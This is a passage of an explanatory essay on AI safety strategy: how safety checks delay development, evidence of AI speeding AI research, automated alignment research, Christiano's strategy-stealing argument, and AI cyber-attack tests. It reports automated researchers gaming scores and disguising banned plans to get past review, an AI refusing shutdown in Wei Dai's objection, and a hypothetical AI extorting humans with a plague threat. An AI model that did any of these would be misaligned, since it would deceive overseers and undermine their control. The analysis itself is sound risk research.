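The delay depends on how long the checks take compared with the research. Suppose a project that skips safety checks builds six generations of AI, each in half the time of the one before. One safe project adds checks that take half as long as the research on each generation. Another relies on people, who need two months to check each generation, however quickly AI has built it.

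| Generation | No checks (months) | Checks take half as long as research (months) | Two-month human check (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 2.375 |
| Total | 23.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |

The two safe projects take almost the same time overall, but their delays are spread differently across the generations. The proportional check takes six months in the first generation and less than six days in the last. The human check takes two months every time, so the last generation takes over six times as long as it would without checks. If the series continued indefinitely, the corner-cutting project would never need more than 24 months in total, and the project with proportional checks would never need more than 36. The project with human checks would fall another two months behind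 the corner-cutting one with every generation.

Over many generations, the outcome depends on whether checking speeds up along with research. In a short race, early delays matter too. When the corner-cutting project finishes its sixth generation, the project with proportional checks is working on its second and the one with human checks is on its third. Either would need a head start of about a year to finish at the same time as the corner-cutting project.

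The gap shrinks if the unfriendly AI also checks its successors. If its checks take a quarter as long as the research, its total rises to 29.5 months, and the project with proportional checks finishes 5.9 months later instead of 11.8.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats evaluation as part of the cycle. In its model, an improvement in AI speeds up research only after a delay, because developers first have to generate, evaluate, train and deploy the next system. A fixed evaluation time limits how fast the whole cycle can go. In the example, the first generation takes fourteen months, including two months for a human check. Even if AI reduced the research time to nothing, the check would still be needed, so no generation could be more than seven times faster than the first.

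### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

The table assumes that research keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could produce such an acceleration without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their simplified model it requires:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

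Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research measures how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, allowing for the possibility that new ideas may become harder to find. Progress speeds up as algorithms improve if the product is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1 unless developers keep adding people and computing power.

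To estimate whether the condition holds, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that the condition holds only if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a rise of about 9% per point since the introduction of coding agents. On these figures, a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by September 2026. However, Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and see evidence that AI's effect on productivity is growing.

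They also explain why an acceleration might stop. If a model depends on two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost. Some processes are also close to their limits. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in making an existing model run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of model.

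In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, an attempt to measure how much of its own research AI performs. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. The 26% describes how the company divides the work, and the effect on speed could be much smaller if the remaining tasks limit the pace.

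More direct evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that test scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

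The result may exaggerate the improvement, because the tests cover tasks that are easy to verify and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Still, there is no sign here of the plateau Salib predicted. That doesn't refute him, because people still direct the research and the AIs have little say in whether it continues.

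Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, estimating that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company as a whole might only have doubled its speed. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long.

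A doubling is far short of the pace of the last generations in the table, but it is enough for human checks to take up a larger share of the schedule. If a new model takes six months of research and two months of checks, the checks take up a quarter of the total time. If AI cuts the research to three months, they take up two-fifths.

### Whether checking can keep up

At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck as Claude has written more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

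Other checks are now mostly automatic. Mint reports that an online monitor screens every action by Anthropic's research agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Another system reviews their activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those transcripts go to people. Such monitoring can speed up along with research, but it is designed to detect misbehaviour by agents already at work. To decide whether to trust a new model, a developer has to predict what it will do in situations it has not yet met.

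AI may also be able to help with that harder task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and had them try to reduce ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards.

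Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and received a score from a separate evaluator. It could then build on its own results and the others'. Chen and colleagues did not let the researchers train the model to imitate a more capable one, and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

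For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method improved the model's results on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

The study also included 28 human researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the automated researchers found a method that scored higher than the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The best automated score also came from about 150 attempts, so it was probably due in part to luck. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, AI searches for promising methods and people refine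 what it finds.

In an early trial closer to the successor problem, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the alignment of an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best brought the unfinished model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. If this were all the safety work a new model needed, a project could do it in days. But the audit covered only the same ten faults, and the unfinished model had already received some training relevant to alignment.

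Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these researchers resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but some disguised a banned plan to get it past review. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that a system that pursued a high score more strongly could manipulate the tests or hide its actions more effectively.

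Chen and colleagues also expect automated alignment research to slow down as the faults become harder to find. Half-hour experiments allow hundreds of attempts, but some faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for several days. If each experiment takes three days and depends on the result of the one before, twenty experiments take two months, as long as the human check in the table, however fast the researcher thinks. Capability research often gets quicker feedback, so they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities.

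Faster checking also helps only if the checks are reliable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues consider a series of AIs in which each helps to align the next. If people and AI know they have not found a way to align the next system, they can delay building it and keep working on the problem. The greater danger is research that looks convincing but contains an error that neither people nor AI can detect, which could happen even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Because an undetected error adds no time to the schedule, the project would seem to have closed the development gap when it had actually built an unfriendly AI.

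## A contest between an aligned majority and an unaligned minority

An unfriendly AI that gets past its developers' checks may do less harm if most other advanced AIs are friendly. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. He hopes that, on average, at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go to things humans like. If he is right, friendly AI only has to keep pace with unfriendly AI to win such a contest.

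Christiano argues that aligned AI only needs to keep pace with unaligned AI. Aligned AI might seem to need an advantage, because an unaligned AI can pursue a single goal from the start, while humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

### Taylor's symmetry argument

The mathematical part comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed total, which Taylor sets at 1, with no one getting less than zero. The game is symmetric if shares depend on what the players do, not who they are, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares. An unknown fact about the world, such as which technology will be the most powerful, may also affect the result.

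With 100 equal players, one of them an unaligned AI and the rest aligned groups, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI chooses a strategy, which may include random choices.
2. Each of the 99 aligned groups adopts the same strategy and makes its own random choices.
3. Because the game is symmetric, all 100 players now have the same expected share, *a*.
4. The shares add up to 1, so 100*a* = 1 and *a* is 1%.
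5. The 99 aligned groups together expect 99%.

The aligned groups don't need to know the unknown fact, because their expected shares equal the AI's whatever that fact is. They also don't need a shared secret, which Taylor considers important because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

More generally, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least that share of the total. It splits into *k* − 1 groups of the same size as the minority, and any players left over can do what they like. A 99 to 1 split leaves nobody over, but if the majority is small, the leftover players may lose heavily. For example, in one game, five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other colour divide the money. Two players who agree to pick different colours always make a profit.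 The other three can form a similar pair, but the third has no partner and pays for everyone else's gains.

An aligned minority has no such guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number and those who name the most popular one divide the total. If a majority of even 51% secretly agrees on a random number between 1 and 1,000, everyone else has one chance in a thousand of guessing it, so the majority takes almost everything. A long development gap could therefore be disastrous if it let unfriendly AI gain the majority first.

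### The strategy-stealing assumption

Real competitors are not identical players in a game, so Christiano needs a further premise, the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much *flexible influence*. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it. Money and computers are flexible, but a factory that can make only paper clips is not.

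The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In Christiano's account, the aligned AI finds its strategy by the same procedure the unaligned AI used, so nobody has to spy on the unaligned AI or copy its moves. If an unaligned AI gets rich by inventing better batteries, an aligned AI can look for inventions just as skilfully, with the profits going to different owners. A majority can also copy a minority's habit of working mainly with those who share its values, whereas a minority gains less from copying the majority because it has fewer potential partners.

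It is less clear whether every strategy has an equivalent. Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. Aligned groups would have to adapt a rival's strategy to their own circumstances, and she leaves open how they could do so.

Christiano thinks present decisions affect the very long run mainly by changing how much weight different preferences have, or by causing extinction. They hardly affect the total resources available, because our choices might move the colonization of space by decades, while the astronomical events that limit those resources take billions of years. On this view, almost nothing would be lost if everyone took twenty years longer to build advanced AI, but a delay would matter if unaligned rivals didn't share it.

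### How much delay a majority can afford

The assumption compares groups that have equally good AI. During a development gap they don't, because the unaligned side can already use advanced AI to gain resources and the aligned side cannot. In a simple model, anyone with advanced AI doubles their resources every *d* months, and the aligned majority gets its AI *g* months after the minority. From then on both sides grow at the same rate, and the aligned share stays at:

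aligned share = 99 / (99 + 2^(*g*/*d*))

| Development gap | Resources double every 4 months | Resources double every month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 3 months | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| 6 months | 97.2% | 60.7% |
| 12 months | 92.5% | 2.4% |
| 24 months | 60.7% | under 0.001% |

The longest gap at which the aligned side keeps its majority is about 26 months at the slower pace and less than seven months at the faster one. A gap of two years, the least that Yudkowsky expects for a long project, would leave it with a narrow majority in a slow takeoff and almost nothing in a fast one.

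A single delay reduces the aligned majority's advantage by a fixed proportion, but permanently slower growth keeps reducing it. If the aligned side doubles its resources every five months and the unaligned side every four, the ratio of aligned to unaligned resources halves every twenty months. A 99-to-1 advantage then disappears in about eleven years, and the aligned side becomes a shrinking minority. Even a smaller lasting difference in growth rates would eventually reduce its share to almost nothing.

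Both calculations assume that the majority lets the minority grow. In a summary of the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes that humans could do better than 99% by coordinating to shut down any unaligned AI. He agrees that a united majority with aligned AI would probably keep its share, but is puzzled about how the world would get into that position. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway, so that most resources end up with unaligned systems. Christiano is particularly concerned that people could lose their majority by handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

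### Failures that involve speed or destruction

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If every smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paper clips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wants paper clips but useless to anyone else. The gap in development time between friendly and unfriendly AI would then be infinite.

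Institutions have a milder version of the same problem. Large groups may work together more effectively when they pursue something easy to measure, such as quarterly profit, and so gain an advantage over groups with subtler aims. Christiano is less worried about this, because companies use most of their influence to pay wages and dividends to people who have values of their own.

Human fragility matters more for the claim about destruction. An aligned AI has to keep people alive, both because they want to live and because they need time to work out what to ask of it. An AI that cares only about paper clips has no population of its own to protect, and it can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans rely on. Christiano adds that the asymmetry could go the other way, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure that may be even easier to damage. He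 thinks an aligned AI could, as a last resort, put people into storage and revive them later. Most people would be very unhappy about this, and he expects it will almost certainly not be necessary.

Persuasion gives attackers a similar opportunity. If an AI does whatever Paul wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what Paul wants, without having to defeat the AI or kill Paul. Isolating Paul would protect him, but it would also cut him off from the people and events that help him decide what he wants.

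Recklessness can also give a small group an advantage, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but the group keeps the gains. For example, an experiment might have a 1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise double the resources of whoever runs it, at other people's expense. A group with 1% of resources would raise its expected share from 1% to 1.98% by running it. A united majority with 99% could gain only the one remaining percentage point, so after accounting for the risk of extinction, its expected share would stay at 99%. Aligned groups could copy this strategy, but that would be foolish, because if a hundred separate groups each ran the experiment, nobody's share would rise and the chance of survival would fall to 37%.

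Christiano isn't very worried about recklessness, since he thinks causing extinction is much easier on purpose than by accident. But some people do want to kill everyone, for example to end all suffering, and the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that they could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage. Their opponents can't match it by copying their strategy, because a barren universe is useless to them.

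### When the total is no longer fixed

Taylor's argument depends on a fixed total, which Lukas Finnveden, who sorted the eleven failures into groups, points out the real world doesn't have. If all hundred players adopt the same destructive strategy, they still end up equal, but the majority gets 99% of only what is left. If the strategy destroys half of an original 100 units, the majority gets 49.5 units, and if it destroys everything, the majority gets nothing.

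The majority may do badly even if nobody destroys anything, because the minority can gain by threatening to. Suppose a future is worth 100 units, of which humans expect 99 and an unaligned AI expects 1. The AI can release a plague that would destroy 60 of the humans' units and none of its own, and it demands 30 units in exchange for not releasing it.

| Outcome | Humans | Unaligned AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
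| No threat | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Humans pay | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Humans refuse and the AI releases the plague | 39 | 1 | 40 |

If humans consider only this demand, they do better by giving in whenever they think the AI is more than 50% likely to carry out its threat. The AI then gets 31% of the outcome with 1% of the resources. Humans can't use the same strategy, because the AI has only one unit to lose.

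Releasing the plague would gain the AI nothing, which weakens its position because it has to convince humans that it would do so anyway. Humans have a reason to refuse even a credible threat, because giving in once invites a second demand, and an AI that expects a refusal may never make a demand at all. Finnveden therefore describes the outcome of such bargaining as unpredictable.

Defence is more dependable. If humans can spend 5 units on vaccines and air filters that reduce the possible damage from 60 units to 6, they keep at least 88 units even if the AI attacks. But they need those defences before the AI has the plague, and having most of the resources helps them little if they go unprotected for too long. The ease of destruction can therefore hurt the friendly side even when its AI has developed just as fast.

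### Wei Dai's objection about human mistakes

In the discussion under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai argues that an aligned AI that defers to people's mistakes will lose to an AI that doesn't. He is thinking of *corrigible* AI, which accepts correction from its users and follows their present wishes. If the users neglect something that will matter in ten years, a corrigible AI may neglect it too, and an unaligned AI that plans further ahead can take advantage of that neglect. Users also can't ask for a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand.

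Christiano answers that users can give very general instructions. A user could ask the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it, or simply to gain flexible influence, and leave the AI to choose a method, such as starting a car company. Even if the AI understood nothing about its user, it should do no worse than an AI looking for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals.

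This did not satisfy Wei Dai. Christiano had earlier described safe AIs that help with narrow tasks, such as scheduling an appointment, and make no effort to pursue short-term goals very different from the user's. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences to argue that AI would be safe, and on much broader ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano replied that the narrow systems were meant for one step in training. The AI that people used would learn from an even smarter one, and would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources were worth having. It would follow the preferences its users would have on reflection, including preferences about resources whose value they couldn't yet see.

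Wei Dai responded with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman AI may know that the AI is getting into better positions, but knowing this doesn't help. The only remedy is to hand every decision to another AI that plays purely to win, and to give up any preferences about how to win.

A person who does that keeps pace, but has less control. Wei Dai notes that an AI guided by its user's preferences on reflection might refuse to shut down if it believed, even wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepts that developers may want to make AI accept correction in every case, as a safeguard against such errors. How much this slows the AI depends on how the correction works. An AI that people can interrupt loses little time while nobody interrupts it, but one that has to wait for approval before every move would lose the chess game on time.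 Wei Dai's objection therefore applies most strongly to designs that require such approval.

### Carlsmith on values that are a handicap in themselves

In a July 2025 talk (*Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values might lose even if alignment took no extra time or effort. He distinguishes the burden of getting an AI to pursue good goals, which includes the development gap, from the disadvantage of having those goals. An AI that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies available than one that will do anything, however quickly its developers built it. An agent that stops to consider whether its strategy causes suffering may fall behind one that doesn't.

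Carlsmith also distinguishes losing a contest from destructive conflict, and he thinks people often confuse the two. In a destructive conflict, every side ends up worse off than it could have been. For example, two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, so both gain from an agreement that holds. He is optimistic that coordination can prevent many such conflicts. But agreement doesn't help if one side's values give it a competitive advantage and that side likes the result.

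His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paper-clip maximizer would gladly agree to ban this, because it needs the galaxy to make paper clips, but the locust-like agent would refuse because it wants to burn galaxies.

A 1% advantage in speed could decide such a race if the first to arrive keeps what it finds. Suppose a friendly fleet leaves Earth at 99% of the speed of light, and a locust fleet follows ten years later, travelling 1% faster. The locusts overtake the friendly fleet after about 1,000 light-years and reach everything beyond that first. Our galaxy alone is roughly 100,000 light-years across. A head start gives the friendly side only a fixed amount of territory, so speed matters more in a long enough race.

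Carlsmith concedes that he chose a rival that suits his argument. A questioner at the talk pointed out that bad agents may also have scruples or vulnerabilities, which could put them at a disadvantage instead. Carlsmith accepted that some of the asymmetries could then disappear, and that real competition might never produce the values he fears. But he thinks competition pushes agents to become more like the locusts, because agents that value power for its own sake tend to gain more of it.

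In the online discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one participant put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%. Distances are so large that whoever reaches some resources first could hold them using a small part of them, while an attacker would have to send far more. On this estimate, ignoring the locusts entirely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. However, an advantage for defence also helps locusts keep whatever they reach first. Another comment lists the race to launch space probes as a separate danger, because it favours those who don't stop to reflect.

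The same comment mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a change in the state of empty space spreads outwards and destroys everything it reaches. An agent that could trigger it would need only a tiny share of resources to destroy what everyone else has. One participant guessed that there is around a 40% chance this is possible, but still expected defence to have the advantage in fights over resources, since vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. However, being able to defend a galaxy against invaders would not protect it from someone willing to destroy it with vacuum decay.

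The majority would have to prevent such an agent from making the attempt. Carlsmith considers banning the creation of agents with locust-like values and limiting their growth and military power. He thinks the best futures would require a lot of this control, but he finds it frightening because whoever enforced it could also impose a totalitarian or stagnant world.

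## Attack and defence in computer security

Nobody can yet test claims about galactic fleets or vacuum decay. Computer security offers better evidence on whether attack is easier than defence, because researchers can count the flaws in a program and measure how much time and money an AI needs to break into a network.

The general argument that attack is easier than defence starts from the fact that a program, like a house, has far more broken versions than working ones, so a random change will usually damage it. A defender also has to protect every weak point, while an attacker may need only one. As Christiano recognized, the people whom a friendly AI protects are also fragile in ways that a machine is not.

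The point about order applies best to an attacker who only wants to wreck something. Most attackers want a particular result, such as a copy of a company's research, and a random change is very unlikely to produce it, so they have to build something too. The point about weak spots is more serious, but its strength depends on how many weak spots there are and how quickly defenders can fix them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

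The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument furthest in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

In Bostrom's main thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. Governments could not keep the secret for long or confiscate all the world's glass. In reality, the material for a bomb is very hard to produce, which Bostrom regards as good luck.

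Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, governments have a limited ability to prevent crimes and no reliable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

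The technology can be dangerous even if not everyone can use it. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If it is a disease that can kill billions after one release, he expects civilization to last only a few years. If 10,000 groups could make such a disease and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of releasing it in any given year, the chance of at least one release within ten years would be about 63%.

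The protection gap for a technology like this opens when somebody discovers the dangerous method and closes when affordable protection exists. Bostrom allows that it may never close, in which case people could survive only by preventing every attempt, through much more effective policing and global government. He considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

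### Why more spending can favour the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that even if attackers have the advantage today, they may lose it as both sides spend more. For example, a country that builds a wall along half its border gains little, because an enemy can go around it. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the attacker is worse off than before. Analysts often express the offence–defence balance as a fixed ratio, which doesn't allow for this change. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, these analysts assume that $6 million would defeat one that cost $2 million.

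Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this reasoning to *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender independently finds *D*, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

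The fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* is the share of flaws that the defender missed. With 100 flaws in the system, the results are:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found half of the flaws, more searching by both helps the defender, because the attacker can no longer use most of the flaws it finds. Better AI tools have the same effect as extra spending, so the model predicts that they will help attackers at first and defenders later.

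This is less reassuring for a defender who must prevent every break-in. If both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws, the defender has missed one, and there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found it. An attacker with a tenth of the resources would have only about a 10% chance of finding it, so a defender who is close to finding every flaw benefits greatly from more resources than the attacker.

The result also depends on whether the two sides find different flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers have rarely found the same flaws as defenders, so a defender's search removes few of the flaws that attackers could use. His argument holds in the model as long as both sides find only a small share of the flaws. But two sides that use similar AI tools may find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term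 effect of automation ambiguous. In the long term, defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

Higher spending benefits defence only in conflicts where the defender can cover every point of attack and each covered point is safe. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If a ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. On average, that is less than one missile in an attack of ten, but four in an attack of a hundred.

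*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim is to strengthen defence either way. However, how long attackers keep any advantage matters for the protection gap.

### AI attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to capture completely, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

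A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months, and both new models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

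AISI then spent five months preparing a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published that December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it could finish, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

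GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run took just over five hours. Human experts had taken five months to build the network, but comparing their time with the AI's mixes up the ease of attack with the speed of AI. A fairer test would have had an equally capable AI defend the network.

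AISI's network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to the attack. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and the models might have done better with a larger budget or human help.

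The missing defenders matter because detection can reverse the usual advantage of attack. *Six thoughts on AI safety*, by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, gives the example of people who ask an AI for dangerous help. If the AI merely refuses, they can keep trying until one request succeeds, but if somebody is watching for such requests, they have to escape notice every time. Someone carrying out a long attack on a network also has to escape notice at every step. A security team with only a 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps will notice the attack about 81% of the time. However, this helps only if the team can respond before the attack is over, and five hours may not be enough.

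Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or could evade a capable security team. But he adds the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### Finding a flaw and repairing it

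Defenders can also use these models. A company could pay a similar amount to have an AI attack a copy of its network and find its weaknesses. Unlike the attacker, the company then has to fix them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this delay, because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, repairs can take years or decades, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Some systems have to run without interruption. Others use software whose developer has gone out of business, or have to keep an old version so that they work with other equipment. Frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, are safer.

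Many ordinary organizations are in between. They benefit when Apple or Google makes its products more secure, but they often also use software written in-house. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that they have to invest in securing that software themselves. Haigh now advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

Developers can give defenders more time by letting them use a new model first. The newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested also went to Anthropic's partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. How much this helps depends on how fast defenders can repair flaws. Suppose a model immediately finds 1,000 flaws in an organization's systems, and the staff can repair 50 a week, so they need twenty weeks. If they get the model eight weeks before attackers do, 600 flaws are still open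 when the attackers start, and repairing them takes another twelve weeks. If the staff can repair 250 a week, they finish in four weeks and the attackers find nothing. A model that finds flaws faster would not help in either case.

Early access works best for a company whose software many others use, since it can repair a flaw once and send the update to everybody. Early access does little for an organization that has its own software and isn't among the chosen partners. By December 2026, AI-assisted attacks had targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. Some of the British department's online services were down for days.

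### Barak and his critics on surviving an unaligned superintelligence

Defenders may also have far more resources than attackers, and Barak argues that this could allow humanity to survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is Kim Jong Un's North Korea, which has an estimated fifty or more nuclear bombs. With those weapons it might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. Barak concludes that the damage an unaligned AI can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everyone else.

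Barak imagines dividing the world's computing power between attackers, defenders and people who only want to make money. Today, governments and others who keep the peace have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. Better AI lets both sides do more with what they have. It may help attackers more, but he argues that this advantage is finite, so defenders with a large enough majority of the computing power should keep the world about as safe as it is now. He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult. For example, killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

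Barak therefore rejects the vulnerable world hypothesis. He expects that if aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover any dangerous technology first, leaving time to prepare. He also thinks the COVID-19 pandemic showed that governments can impose harsh measures much more quickly than Bostrom assumed.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with part of this. In an online discussion with Barak, he wrote that people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans. He guessed that defence would not be at much of a disadvantage once technology was advanced enough, but he worries about the years before then. His example was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which the immune systems of people and plants might not recognize. He thought about fifty experts could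 in principle create them, given enough time and money, and that most people would probably die as a result.

Barak replied that 5,000 experts working on defence would have a good chance against 50 attackers. Greenblatt doubted that even this many could keep deaths below 30%, and thought defenders might need well over a hundred times the attackers' resources. If so, the 99-to-1 majority in Christiano's example would be too small. Another participant expected mirror bacteria to be too hard to make, and thought people would eventually find a way to counter them. Barak said he was not an expert in biology and was unsure whether intelligence limited either side. These figures are guesses, so they can't establish the ratio, but they show that an attacker's advantage can be finite and still too large for a realistic majority to overcome.

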